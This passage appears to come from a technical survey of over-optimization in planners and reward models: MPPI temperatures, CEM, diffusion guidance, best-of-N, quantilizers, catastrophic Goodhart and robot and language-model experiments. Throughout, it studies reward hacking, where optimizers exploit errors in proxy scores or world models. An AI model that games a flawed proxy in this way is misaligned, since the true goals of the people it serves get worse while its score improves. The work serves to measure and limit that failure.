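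The number of variants matters most at low temperatures. When T is high, extra variants only make the average more accurate. When T is so low that the lowest-cost variant gets nearly all the weight, the planner behaves like best-of-N, and more variants mean more pressure. The number of updates matters at any temperature. *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (Inoue, Huang and Kalise, 2026) restates the known result that an exact MPPI update is a gradient step on a smoothed version of the cost, with a step size proportional to 1/T. Repeated updates therefore add pressure in the same way as further steps of gradient descent.

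The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws action sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the best few as elites, fits a new normal distribution to them and repeats. A typical run has 30 rounds of 300 sequences with 30 elites, which is an elite fraction of 10 per cent. Like other rules based on rank, CEM ignores the scale of the costs. One round of selection can raise a sequence's probability by at most a factor of 10, but refitting and repeating remove that limit. If the cost falls steadily in one direction, each round shrinks the spread in that direction to about 41 per cent of what it was. The KL divergence from the original distribution eventually grows by about 0.9 nats per round, although the centre never moves more than three of the original standard deviations. An elite fraction of 10 per cent therefore applies much more optimization pressure in CEM than in a quantilizer.

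A diffusion planner uses a diffusion model trained on recorded behaviour to turn random noise into a plausible plan by removing the noise in small steps. Guidance pushes each step towards a higher predicted return, and the guidance scale sets the strength of the push. Dai and Du identify this scale with 1/T and the diffusion model with the reference distribution, although the guided steps sample the Boltzmann distribution only approximately. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) lists the alternative of drawing N unguided plans and keeping the one that a separate critic rates best. As with any choice among N reference draws, this can make a plan at most N times as likely as it is under the reference distribution.

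### When the average is not a good plan

MPPI returns a weighted average of its variants, and the average of good plans can be a bad plan. Suppose a car can pass one metre to the left or right of a post with a half-metre radius. If both routes score equally well, they get equal weight, and their average leads straight into the post.

A lower temperature can help here. If the left route's energy is lower by 1, then at T = 1 that route gets 73 per cent of the weight and the average path passes 0.46 metres from the centre of the post, which is still a collision. At T = 0.25 the left route gets 98 per cent and the average path passes 0.96 metres from the centre. Raising the temperature out of caution would make a collision more likely.

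In *Path Integral Control with Rollout Clustering and Dynamic Obstacles* (2024), Patrick and Bakolas show several cases where the weighted average is unsafe, and they group similar trajectories to reduce the danger. In an experiment from *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026), averaging tended to keep a simulated car heading straight for an obstacle, while a version that kept two separate clusters of plans preserved both routes.

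CEM has the same weakness when it returns the mean of its elites. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that the planner never scores that mean. The cap of N also doesn't apply to an average, which may not be one of the N draws. A planner can at least score the average before acting on it and fall back on the best single variant if it scores badly.

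### Varying the temperature and the guidance scale

Inoue and colleagues tested low and high temperatures on simulated control tasks. In one, a vehicle could go through a narrow gap between two obstacles or take a wide detour. The smoothed cost in MPPI covers a plan and noisy copies of it, and adds a penalty of −T times the log of the share of copies that avoid a collision. If one copy in five is safe, the penalty is 24 at T = 15 and 483 at T = 300. A high temperature therefore favours the detour.

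At T = 300, standard MPPI used the gap in all 100 trials instead of taking the detour, because it searches only near its current plan. A version that searched from many starting points took the detour in 94 trials and raised the median clearance from 0.35 to 0.72, at almost the same cost. In a more cluttered course at T = 3,000, the wider search had a much higher cost than standard MPPI (457 against 265). Raising the temperature also increased standard MPPI's median cost on a robot-arm task, from 273 at T = 3 to 694 at T = 300. The cost function was correct in all these tests, so they show how much a higher temperature can worsen performance, but not how well it protects against a wrong energy.

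In guidance experiments, intermediate guidance scales performed best. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to propose intermediate goals, performance peaked at a scale of about 3 for locomotion and 5 for manipulation. Very strong guidance tended to produce goals that the agent couldn't reach. *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the best results at 10 or 15 and weaker results below 5 and above 20. The scales aren't comparable between methods, so a value from one paper can't be used to choose the scale for another system.

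### Searching longer

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) give the clearest evidence that extra search can damage a plan. They studied world models that predict a numerical summary of future images, and used the distance between the predicted and goal images as the energy. In one task, an agent had to go through a door in a wall. They ran CEM once per problem, without replanning, and carried out its current plan after every round.

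| Rounds of CEM | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. At round 10, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but by round 20 only 44 per cent did. From then on, the planner was choosing candidates mostly because of errors in the model's predictions.

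Tian and colleagues traced the damage to a fault in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as the images did, and the planner exploited this mismatch by choosing oversized actions. Repairing the energy helped much more than reducing the pressure. Correcting the positions raised success to 82 per cent after the full 30 rounds, while stopping CEM at its best round gave only 56 per cent. They also raised success to 76 per cent without retraining the model, by penalizing plans whose actions don't match the changes the model predicts.

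The effect isn't universal. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. Some of the seven used CEM and others used MPPI.

Gradient planners can show the same pattern. *CriticJEPA* (2026) followed one for up to 90 steps and found that the gap between true and predicted cost grew from 8.6 to 16.7 as the predicted error fell. But *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with MPPI exploited model errors more than sampling alone did. All the planners it tested overestimated their returns by similar amounts, about 2.1 for ten-step plans and 2.5 for thirty-step plans.

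Too little search also hurts performance. Zhang and Li compared 5 rounds of 64 sequences with 30 rounds of 300. On PushT, the larger search raised the success of a single plan from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent. This is compatible with the decline that Tian and colleagues found, because success could peak between the two budgets. After the larger search, the top-scored candidate did no better than one drawn at random from the last round (75.7 against 76.9 per cent in a maze task), so ranking the final candidates by energy made little difference.

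*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for smaller search budgets that kept success close to that of the full search, which was usually 9,000 sequences. The selected budgets ranged from 3.3 to 80 per cent of the full one. Smaller budgets sometimes lowered success by a few percentage points, but one model solved all its robot-arm problems with 3.3 per cent of the budget and only 85 per cent of them with the full budget. Another model needed 80 per cent of the budget on the same task, so the right amount of search has to be found separately for each model and task.

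### Replanning after every action

Most of these planners replan after one or a few actions, as in LeCun's planning cycle. Replanning this often corrects many mistakes. In Zhang and Li's maze task, replanning raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 per cent with the larger search, but it added less than a point on PushT.

Replanning also weakens a limit on how much more likely a plan can become. If a search can't make any plan more than 10 times as likely, it can't make any first action more than 10 times as likely either. But the limit applies to each search separately, so ten searches can again multiply the probability of a ten-step course of action by 10 billion.

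This can happen with the earlier sequence of ten tempting actions. Suppose the energy counts each step half as much as the one before, a strong form of the discounting that planners often use. The first step then outweighs all the later ones together, so the best 10 per cent of plans are exactly those that begin with the tempting action. The planner takes that action, plans again and faces the same choice. After ten searches it is certain to have completed the harmful sequence, even though every search stayed within its limit.

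An exact Boltzmann sampler avoids this if the costs add up over the steps, the dynamics are deterministic, and T, p0 and the end of the task stay fixed. Sampling the rest of the plan again after each action then gives the same distribution over complete plans as sampling once, because the costs of the steps already taken are the same for every continuation and cancel. A quantilizer lacks this property because it ranks the remaining plans again each time. A sampler that adjusts T to use a full KL budget at every search also lacks it.

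Working planners rarely meet those conditions. Their horizon usually moves forward with them, so the total departure from the reference keeps growing as long as they run. MPPI also starts each search from the previous plan, so an action first planned ten steps ahead has been updated ten times by the time the system carries it out. As with other repeated reweighting, the pressure can then approach that of temperature T/10.

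A system can enforce a limit on the whole run by tracking the product of the probability ratios of the actions it has taken so far. Dividing the total cap by this product gives the largest ratio it may use for the next action. This requires the probability of each action under both the planner and the reference, which is easier to obtain for a short list of options than for an average of noisy variants.

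Replanning helps with wrong predictions because the next observation can expose them. It doesn't help with a wrong cost function, because no observation will contradict it. It also doesn't correct the false assumption of luck. The planner that chose the lottery ticket will buy another after each losing draw, because losing doesn't change how it weights the next draw.

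## Testing a setting when the energy is partly wrong

Over-optimization begins when lower energy is no longer associated with higher true value among the system's current outputs. An operator can't find that point from the energy alone and has to test for it. Below, true value measures what people want from the system, and the proxy score is the energy with its sign reversed.

### A test procedure

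The same procedure works for temperature, inference steps and number of candidates.

1. Choose a measure of true value that doesn't depend on the energy, such as whether a robot opened the drawer, whether a proof passes a checker, or the verdict of people who didn't label the training data.
2. Measure the reference distribution with no optimization, as a baseline.
3. Vary one setting at a time, in factors of two or three, and go well past the value planned for deployment. With gradient descent, one long run covers all the shorter step counts if the program saves the candidate after every step.
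4. At each setting, record the average proxy score, the average true value, the KL divergence if it can be estimated, and the number of serious failures.
5. Find the setting at which true value stops rising while the proxy score still improves.
6. Choose a weaker setting than that one, and test the final combination of settings on fresh inputs.
7. Repeat the test whenever the energy, the reference distribution, the search procedure or the length of the task changes.

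Step 5 tests for a peak in true value rather than a gap between the two curves because, as shown below, ordinary noise opens a gap from the start even when more pressure still raises true value.

Step 6 uses the weaker setting to allow for sampling error. If two settings have success rates near 50 per cent that differ by 5 points, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 runs of each. Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates how good it is, which is the reason for using fresh inputs. The combination needs its own test because the settings interact, as the temperature and the number of candidates do in MPPI.

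Independence in step 1 is easy to lose. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested a simulated robot arm whose score came from one person's preferences. When the same person's judgements also set the strength of the search, the arm opened a drawer in 5 of 10 runs. When another person's judgements set the strength, the arm searched much less and opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

### Rare disasters

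Testing a setting's average value reveals little about rare disasters. If n independent runs contain no disasters, the 95 per cent upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3/n. So 1,000 runs without a disaster are still compatible with a rate of about one in 333.

The average from a test can even favour the more dangerous setting. Suppose a lower temperature adds 0.1 to the value of every run but brings a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000. This lowers the expected value of a run by about 0.9. But a test of 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such loss, and the lower temperature would then have the higher average.

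Best-of-N and quantilizers ease this problem because they cap how many times more likely a disaster can become than under the reference distribution. Testers can estimate the disaster rate under the reference and multiply it by the cap. If 300,000 reference draws contain no disaster, the reference rate is probably below one in 100,000, so the rate under best-of-10, which is at most ten times higher, is probably below one in 10,000. Gradient descent has no such cap, so its testers need disaster-free runs at the deployed setting.

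### How the kind of error shapes the curve

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent standard normal variables under the reference distribution, and the proxy score is V + X. The Boltzmann weight exp((V + X)/T) is the product of exp(V/T) and exp(X/T), so tempering acts on each variable separately and raises each mean by 1/T. At T = 0.5, the mean true value is 2, the mean proxy score is 4, and the KL divergence from the reference distribution is 4 nats. At T = 0.25, these figures are 4, 8 and 16. The mean true value equals the square root of the KL divergence at every temperature, so it keeps rising as the temperature falls.

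Half of the proxy's gain is real here because V and X have equal variances. In general the real share is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

which is one tenth if the error has a variance of 9. Errors like this waste effort, but they give no reason to optimize less.

If V and X are jointly normal but correlated, true value changes by (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/T. A negative covariance makes the slope shallower, and a strongly negative one makes true value fall from the start. Neither produces a peak, because tempering leaves the covariance of jointly normal variables unchanged. True value can rise and then fall only if the relation between score and value changes as the outputs move away from the reference.

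Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example with mild-looking errors. V is a standard normal variable. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise it is zero. The error averages zero at every value of V. Yet nearly all outputs with a very high score are mediocre ones with a lucky error, because a score of 10 from V alone is far rarer than one from V plus noise. As the required score rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass stays bounded. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it is 1, because among the noisy outputs those with V near 1 need the least luck.)

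### Heavy tails

An error has a heavy tail, in the definition that Kwa and colleagues use, if

e^(tx) × P(X > x)

grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. Very large errors are then rare, but less rare than any exponential curve would make them. The average of exp(X/T) is at least e^(x/T) × P(X > x) for every x, so it is infinite at every temperature. If the proxy score has such a tail, the normalizing sum Z is infinite and the Boltzmann distribution doesn't exist. An error whose tail shrinks like e^(−x) is a borderline case. It counts as light-tailed, but a Boltzmann distribution exists only for T above 1.

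Real systems have finitely many outputs, so Z is always finite. But a sampler at a low temperature can still put nearly all its probability on the few outputs with the largest errors.

A limit on KL doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1 per cent lifts the average score by about 15 and requires a KL of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of errors above 100,000 to one in 10,000 lifts the average score by the same amount but requires only 0.002 nats. By going further into the tail, an optimizer can raise the average proxy score by any amount with an arbitrarily small KL.

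Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed proxy score with a finite mean, including when a language model is rewarded for its finished text. The proof doesn't assume that value and error are independent. If the true value is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference level as the KL shrinks to zero, so the gain in score brings no gain in true value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

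They also study an optimizer that draws at random from the outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to its reference level under these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stricter form of heavy-tailed.
- V has a sufficiently thinner tail: the chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, becomes negligible beside the chance that X does.

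The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds in this case, but a very small q brings no benefit. When errors are light-tailed, by contrast, true value V grows without limit as developers reduce the KL penalty, provided that V is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, V and the error X are independent, and the score is continuous.

These theorems show that worthless high-scoring policies exist, but not that training will find them. To check whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that this model's errors are light-tailed, though 16,000 samples are too few to show what happens in the rarest millionth. Clipping the score would remove a heavy tail, but it can create a new error when the true value is heavy-tailed. For example,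 if a trading program is scored on clipped profits and losses, a ruinous loss is penalized no more than a loss at the clipping limit.

### Curves measured on language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that later work copies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on preference labels from the gold model, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

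The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted:

best-of-N: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how fast over-optimization erodes it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Independent normal noise can't produce such a peak, and Kwa and colleagues attribute the peak to dependence between error and value.

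Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods by KL. In their setup, a KL penalty worked like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given KL, although they suspect this result depends on training details. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

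How much pressure a proxy can bear also depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that the gain in true value is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million at most 5.4σ. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-log pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons,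 and report that it explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

### Locating the peak

Best-of-N depends only on how the proxy ranks the candidates, so an engineer can calculate its results for many values of N from one pool of reference draws with both proxy and true scores. HedgeTune, a method proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, does this by converting proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1, estimating the average true value at each rank, and solving for the N at which the expected true value stops rising.

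For example, suppose true value equals the rank up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it. The expected true value of best-of-N is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1)

This is 0.45 at N = 1, peaks at 0.62 at N = 4, and falls to 0.32 at N = 20 and below 0.01 at N = 100.

HedgeTune also tunes best-of-Poisson, the near-Boltzmann rule described earlier, and soft best-of-N. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. For a fixed N, the average true value peaks at the temperature where the covariance between true value and proxy rank among the selected outputs reaches zero, as for any Boltzmann sampler. Softer selection isn't always better. In the example above, the best Boltzmann sampler over the ranks reaches 0.59, less than plain best-of-4, because it puts more of its probability on the faulty top ranks.

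In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the true score fall among the answers that the proxy ranked highest. Even when the drop affected only the top 5 per cent, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-N once N reached about 50. In another experiment, they trained small proxies on preferences from a gold model, in some cases with 25 per cent label noise, and applied them to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in true reward where over-optimization occurred, but the best setting was no optimization where the proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout.

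They also state a theorem that needs a further condition: for any bounded true reward, the true-value curve has at most one peak or trough. Suppose true value is 0 for the worst half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Best-of-N then averages 0.49 at N = 1, 0.90 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and nearly 1 at N = 100,000, so the curve has both a peak and a trough. A single peak, which would be easy to search for, is guaranteed only if true value rises and falls once along the ranking. A sweep over N therefore shows how true value behaves only within the range it covered, and a pool of 1,000 scored outputs contains almost no information about selection at N = 1,000 or beyond.

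### Tests on robots

Bakshi and Bose tested MPPI, the planner that averages noisy plans weighted by exp(score/T). Each search used 256 plans, sampled around the behaviour of a policy that imitates demonstrations. A small network trained on preferences between pairs of clips scored the plans. The planner predicted outcomes with the true simulator, so they could separate errors in the score from errors in a world model. The table gives the true return, where higher is better.

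| Task and labels | Imitation alone | Learned score, T = 3 | Learned score, T = 0.01 | True score, T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

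Hard search against the learned score did worse than gentle search on all five rows. On the hopping robot, hard search did worse even with the true score, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead. On another task, opening a window, hard search helped with every set of labels. Within each task, true return fitted a curve of the same form as Gao's for best-of-N. True return peaked at a KL of roughly 1 to 1.4 nats for the running and hopping robots, and fell from the start for the drawer and plate tasks.

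Agreement with held-out preferences, the usual check on a learned score, did not predict failure under hard search. The score trained on human labels agreed with 97 per cent of held-out preferences, the highest of any score, but the planner using it never opened the drawer under hard search. People had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call, and the planner needed the fine distinctions missing from those labels.

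A better predictor was the correlation ρ between proxy score and true return among the plans the planner itself proposes. At low pressure the gain in true value is approximately

√2 × ρ × (standard deviation of true value) × √KL

This follows from the rates at which cooling changes true value and KL, and it matched the measured slope to within 6 per cent in eleven of thirteen settings. The drawer score trained on 500 labels had 88 per cent held-out accuracy but a ρ of only 0.07. Measuring ρ on a few hundred proposed candidates takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before any sweep.

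*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a simulator scored each for progress and safety. The simulator had one of three deliberate faults: 10 centimetres of noise in object positions, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. The test covered 60 tasks with ten runs each.

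On average, selection with a faulty simulator still helped a little. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, against 49.8 with an accurate simulator. Results were much worse for some groups of tasks. In one group, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 per cent between 30 and 75 candidates, while safety violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so they illustrate the failure but don't measure how common it is.

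They also tried soft best-of-75 at four values of the strength β, an inverse temperature measured in units of the typical spread of the scores. The table compares hard selection with the best softer setting they report for each fault.

| Fault in the simulator | Safe completion, hard | Safe completion, soft | Violations, hard | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
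| Under-responsive arm (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive arm (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Intermediate strengths helped, but no single β was best on both measures for every fault. With 600 runs per setting, the larger gains in safe completion are about one and a half standard errors, so the evidence for any particular β is weak.

More candidates also produced more unsafe actions that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. Under position noise, Khattar and colleagues removed every candidate with a predicted violation and took the best of the rest. The number of decisions with an unsafe action still rose from 95 to 161 when the number of candidates increased from five to 75. A safety filter can't remove these actions if it relies on the same faulty predictions.

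### Correcting the energy instead

The rival approach improves the energy and then optimizes it hard. One way to improve it is to combine several scores with fitted weights, as in the method of Wang and colleagues described earlier. They tested this on grade-school mathematics with four small language models. One model proposed up to 200 answers, all four scored them, and the weights were fitted on 200 solved problems. With the weakest proposer, ordinary samples were right 43.7 per cent of the time, sampling by the combined score was right 60.1 per cent of the time, and always taking the highest-scoring answer was right 62.8 per cent of the time. With the strongest proposer, the three figures were 81.5, 83.9 and 84.3 per cent. Taking the highest-scoring answer beat sampling for all four proposers, so once the score was good enough, full pressure on the available candidates worked better.

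The correction's effect depends on how well it is calibrated. Khattar and colleagues fitted weights in the same way for the robot policy. For the over-responsive arm, this slightly improved both measures on tasks not used in the fit. For the under-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent. Under position noise, the fit gave predicted safety a weight of zero, and violations rose from 8.5 to 9.2 per cent.

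A pessimistic energy adds a penalty where the energy is uncertain. A common version trains several models and uses

average energy + k × standard deviation across the models

If one plan has an average energy of −5 with a standard deviation of 4, and another has −3 with 0.5, adding k standard deviations to each average with k = 1 gives −1 and −2.5, so the second plan is chosen instead of the first. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, this penalty raised the return on the drawer task with simulated labels from 504 to 801 under hard search. With human labels it hardly helped, and the drawer opened in only one of ten runs. Models trained on the same labels share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

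Pessimism can also start from the size of the error. If σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier guarantees that

gain in true value ≥ gain in proxy score − σ × √chi-squared

The rule with the best guarantee gives each candidate a weight that rises linearly with its score, with a floor at zero. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the score, no rule guarantees a gain, and the best choice is not to search. Under this account of the error, distrusting the energy and limiting the pressure are equivalent. Huang and colleagues proposed inference-time pessimism, a method for language models that draws one answer using weights of this kind. Their lower bound uses the same divergence.

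Bakshi and Bose estimate σ, the spread of the score's error, from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the score ranks a share c of the pairs correctly, they take ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), which is 0.71 for c = 75 per cent and zero for c = 50 per cent. They then set σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the score. When the pairs were ranked by true return, the planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate. With the human-label score, it did not search. Its caution lowered its score on the running robot to 357, compared with 412 for imitation alone.

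New labels from where the search goes helped most. When half of the 500 labels went to the planner's own trajectories, hard search on the drawer scored 834 instead of 504. With the pessimistic average as well, it scored 975, which is higher than imitation alone.

### From selection to gradient descent

Most of these experiments choose among candidates that a reference model proposed, or average them. The covariance condition for a peak also applies to Langevin dynamics once it has reached its Boltzmann distribution. The chi-squared guarantee holds for any output distribution with a finite chi-squared divergence. This divergence is infinite for a minimizer of continuous variables, so the guarantee gives no bound in that case.

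The measured thresholds don't carry over to other optimizers. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning peaked at different KL values against the same proxies, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent to match either. Stronger optimizers also did more damage. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, a version of CEM that favoured uncertain plans performed best with the true score, but with the learned score it never succeeded at sliding the plate.

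Gradients can also reach outputs that would never appear among the samples a selection rule chooses from. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence had a probability of about one in 10^582 under the chat model. It scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, so the search found no enormous error in Starling, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

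Published curves therefore give a designer reason to expect a peak under gradient descent, but they can't be used to locate it. A correlation measured among the starting candidates describes only the first few steps, so testers should measure it again among the candidates after 10, 20 and 40 steps of descent. They can also compare each run's true value before and after each block of steps. Because both measurements share a starting point, much of the variation between runs cancels, and the test can detect a downturn with fewer runs than a comparison of separate batches.
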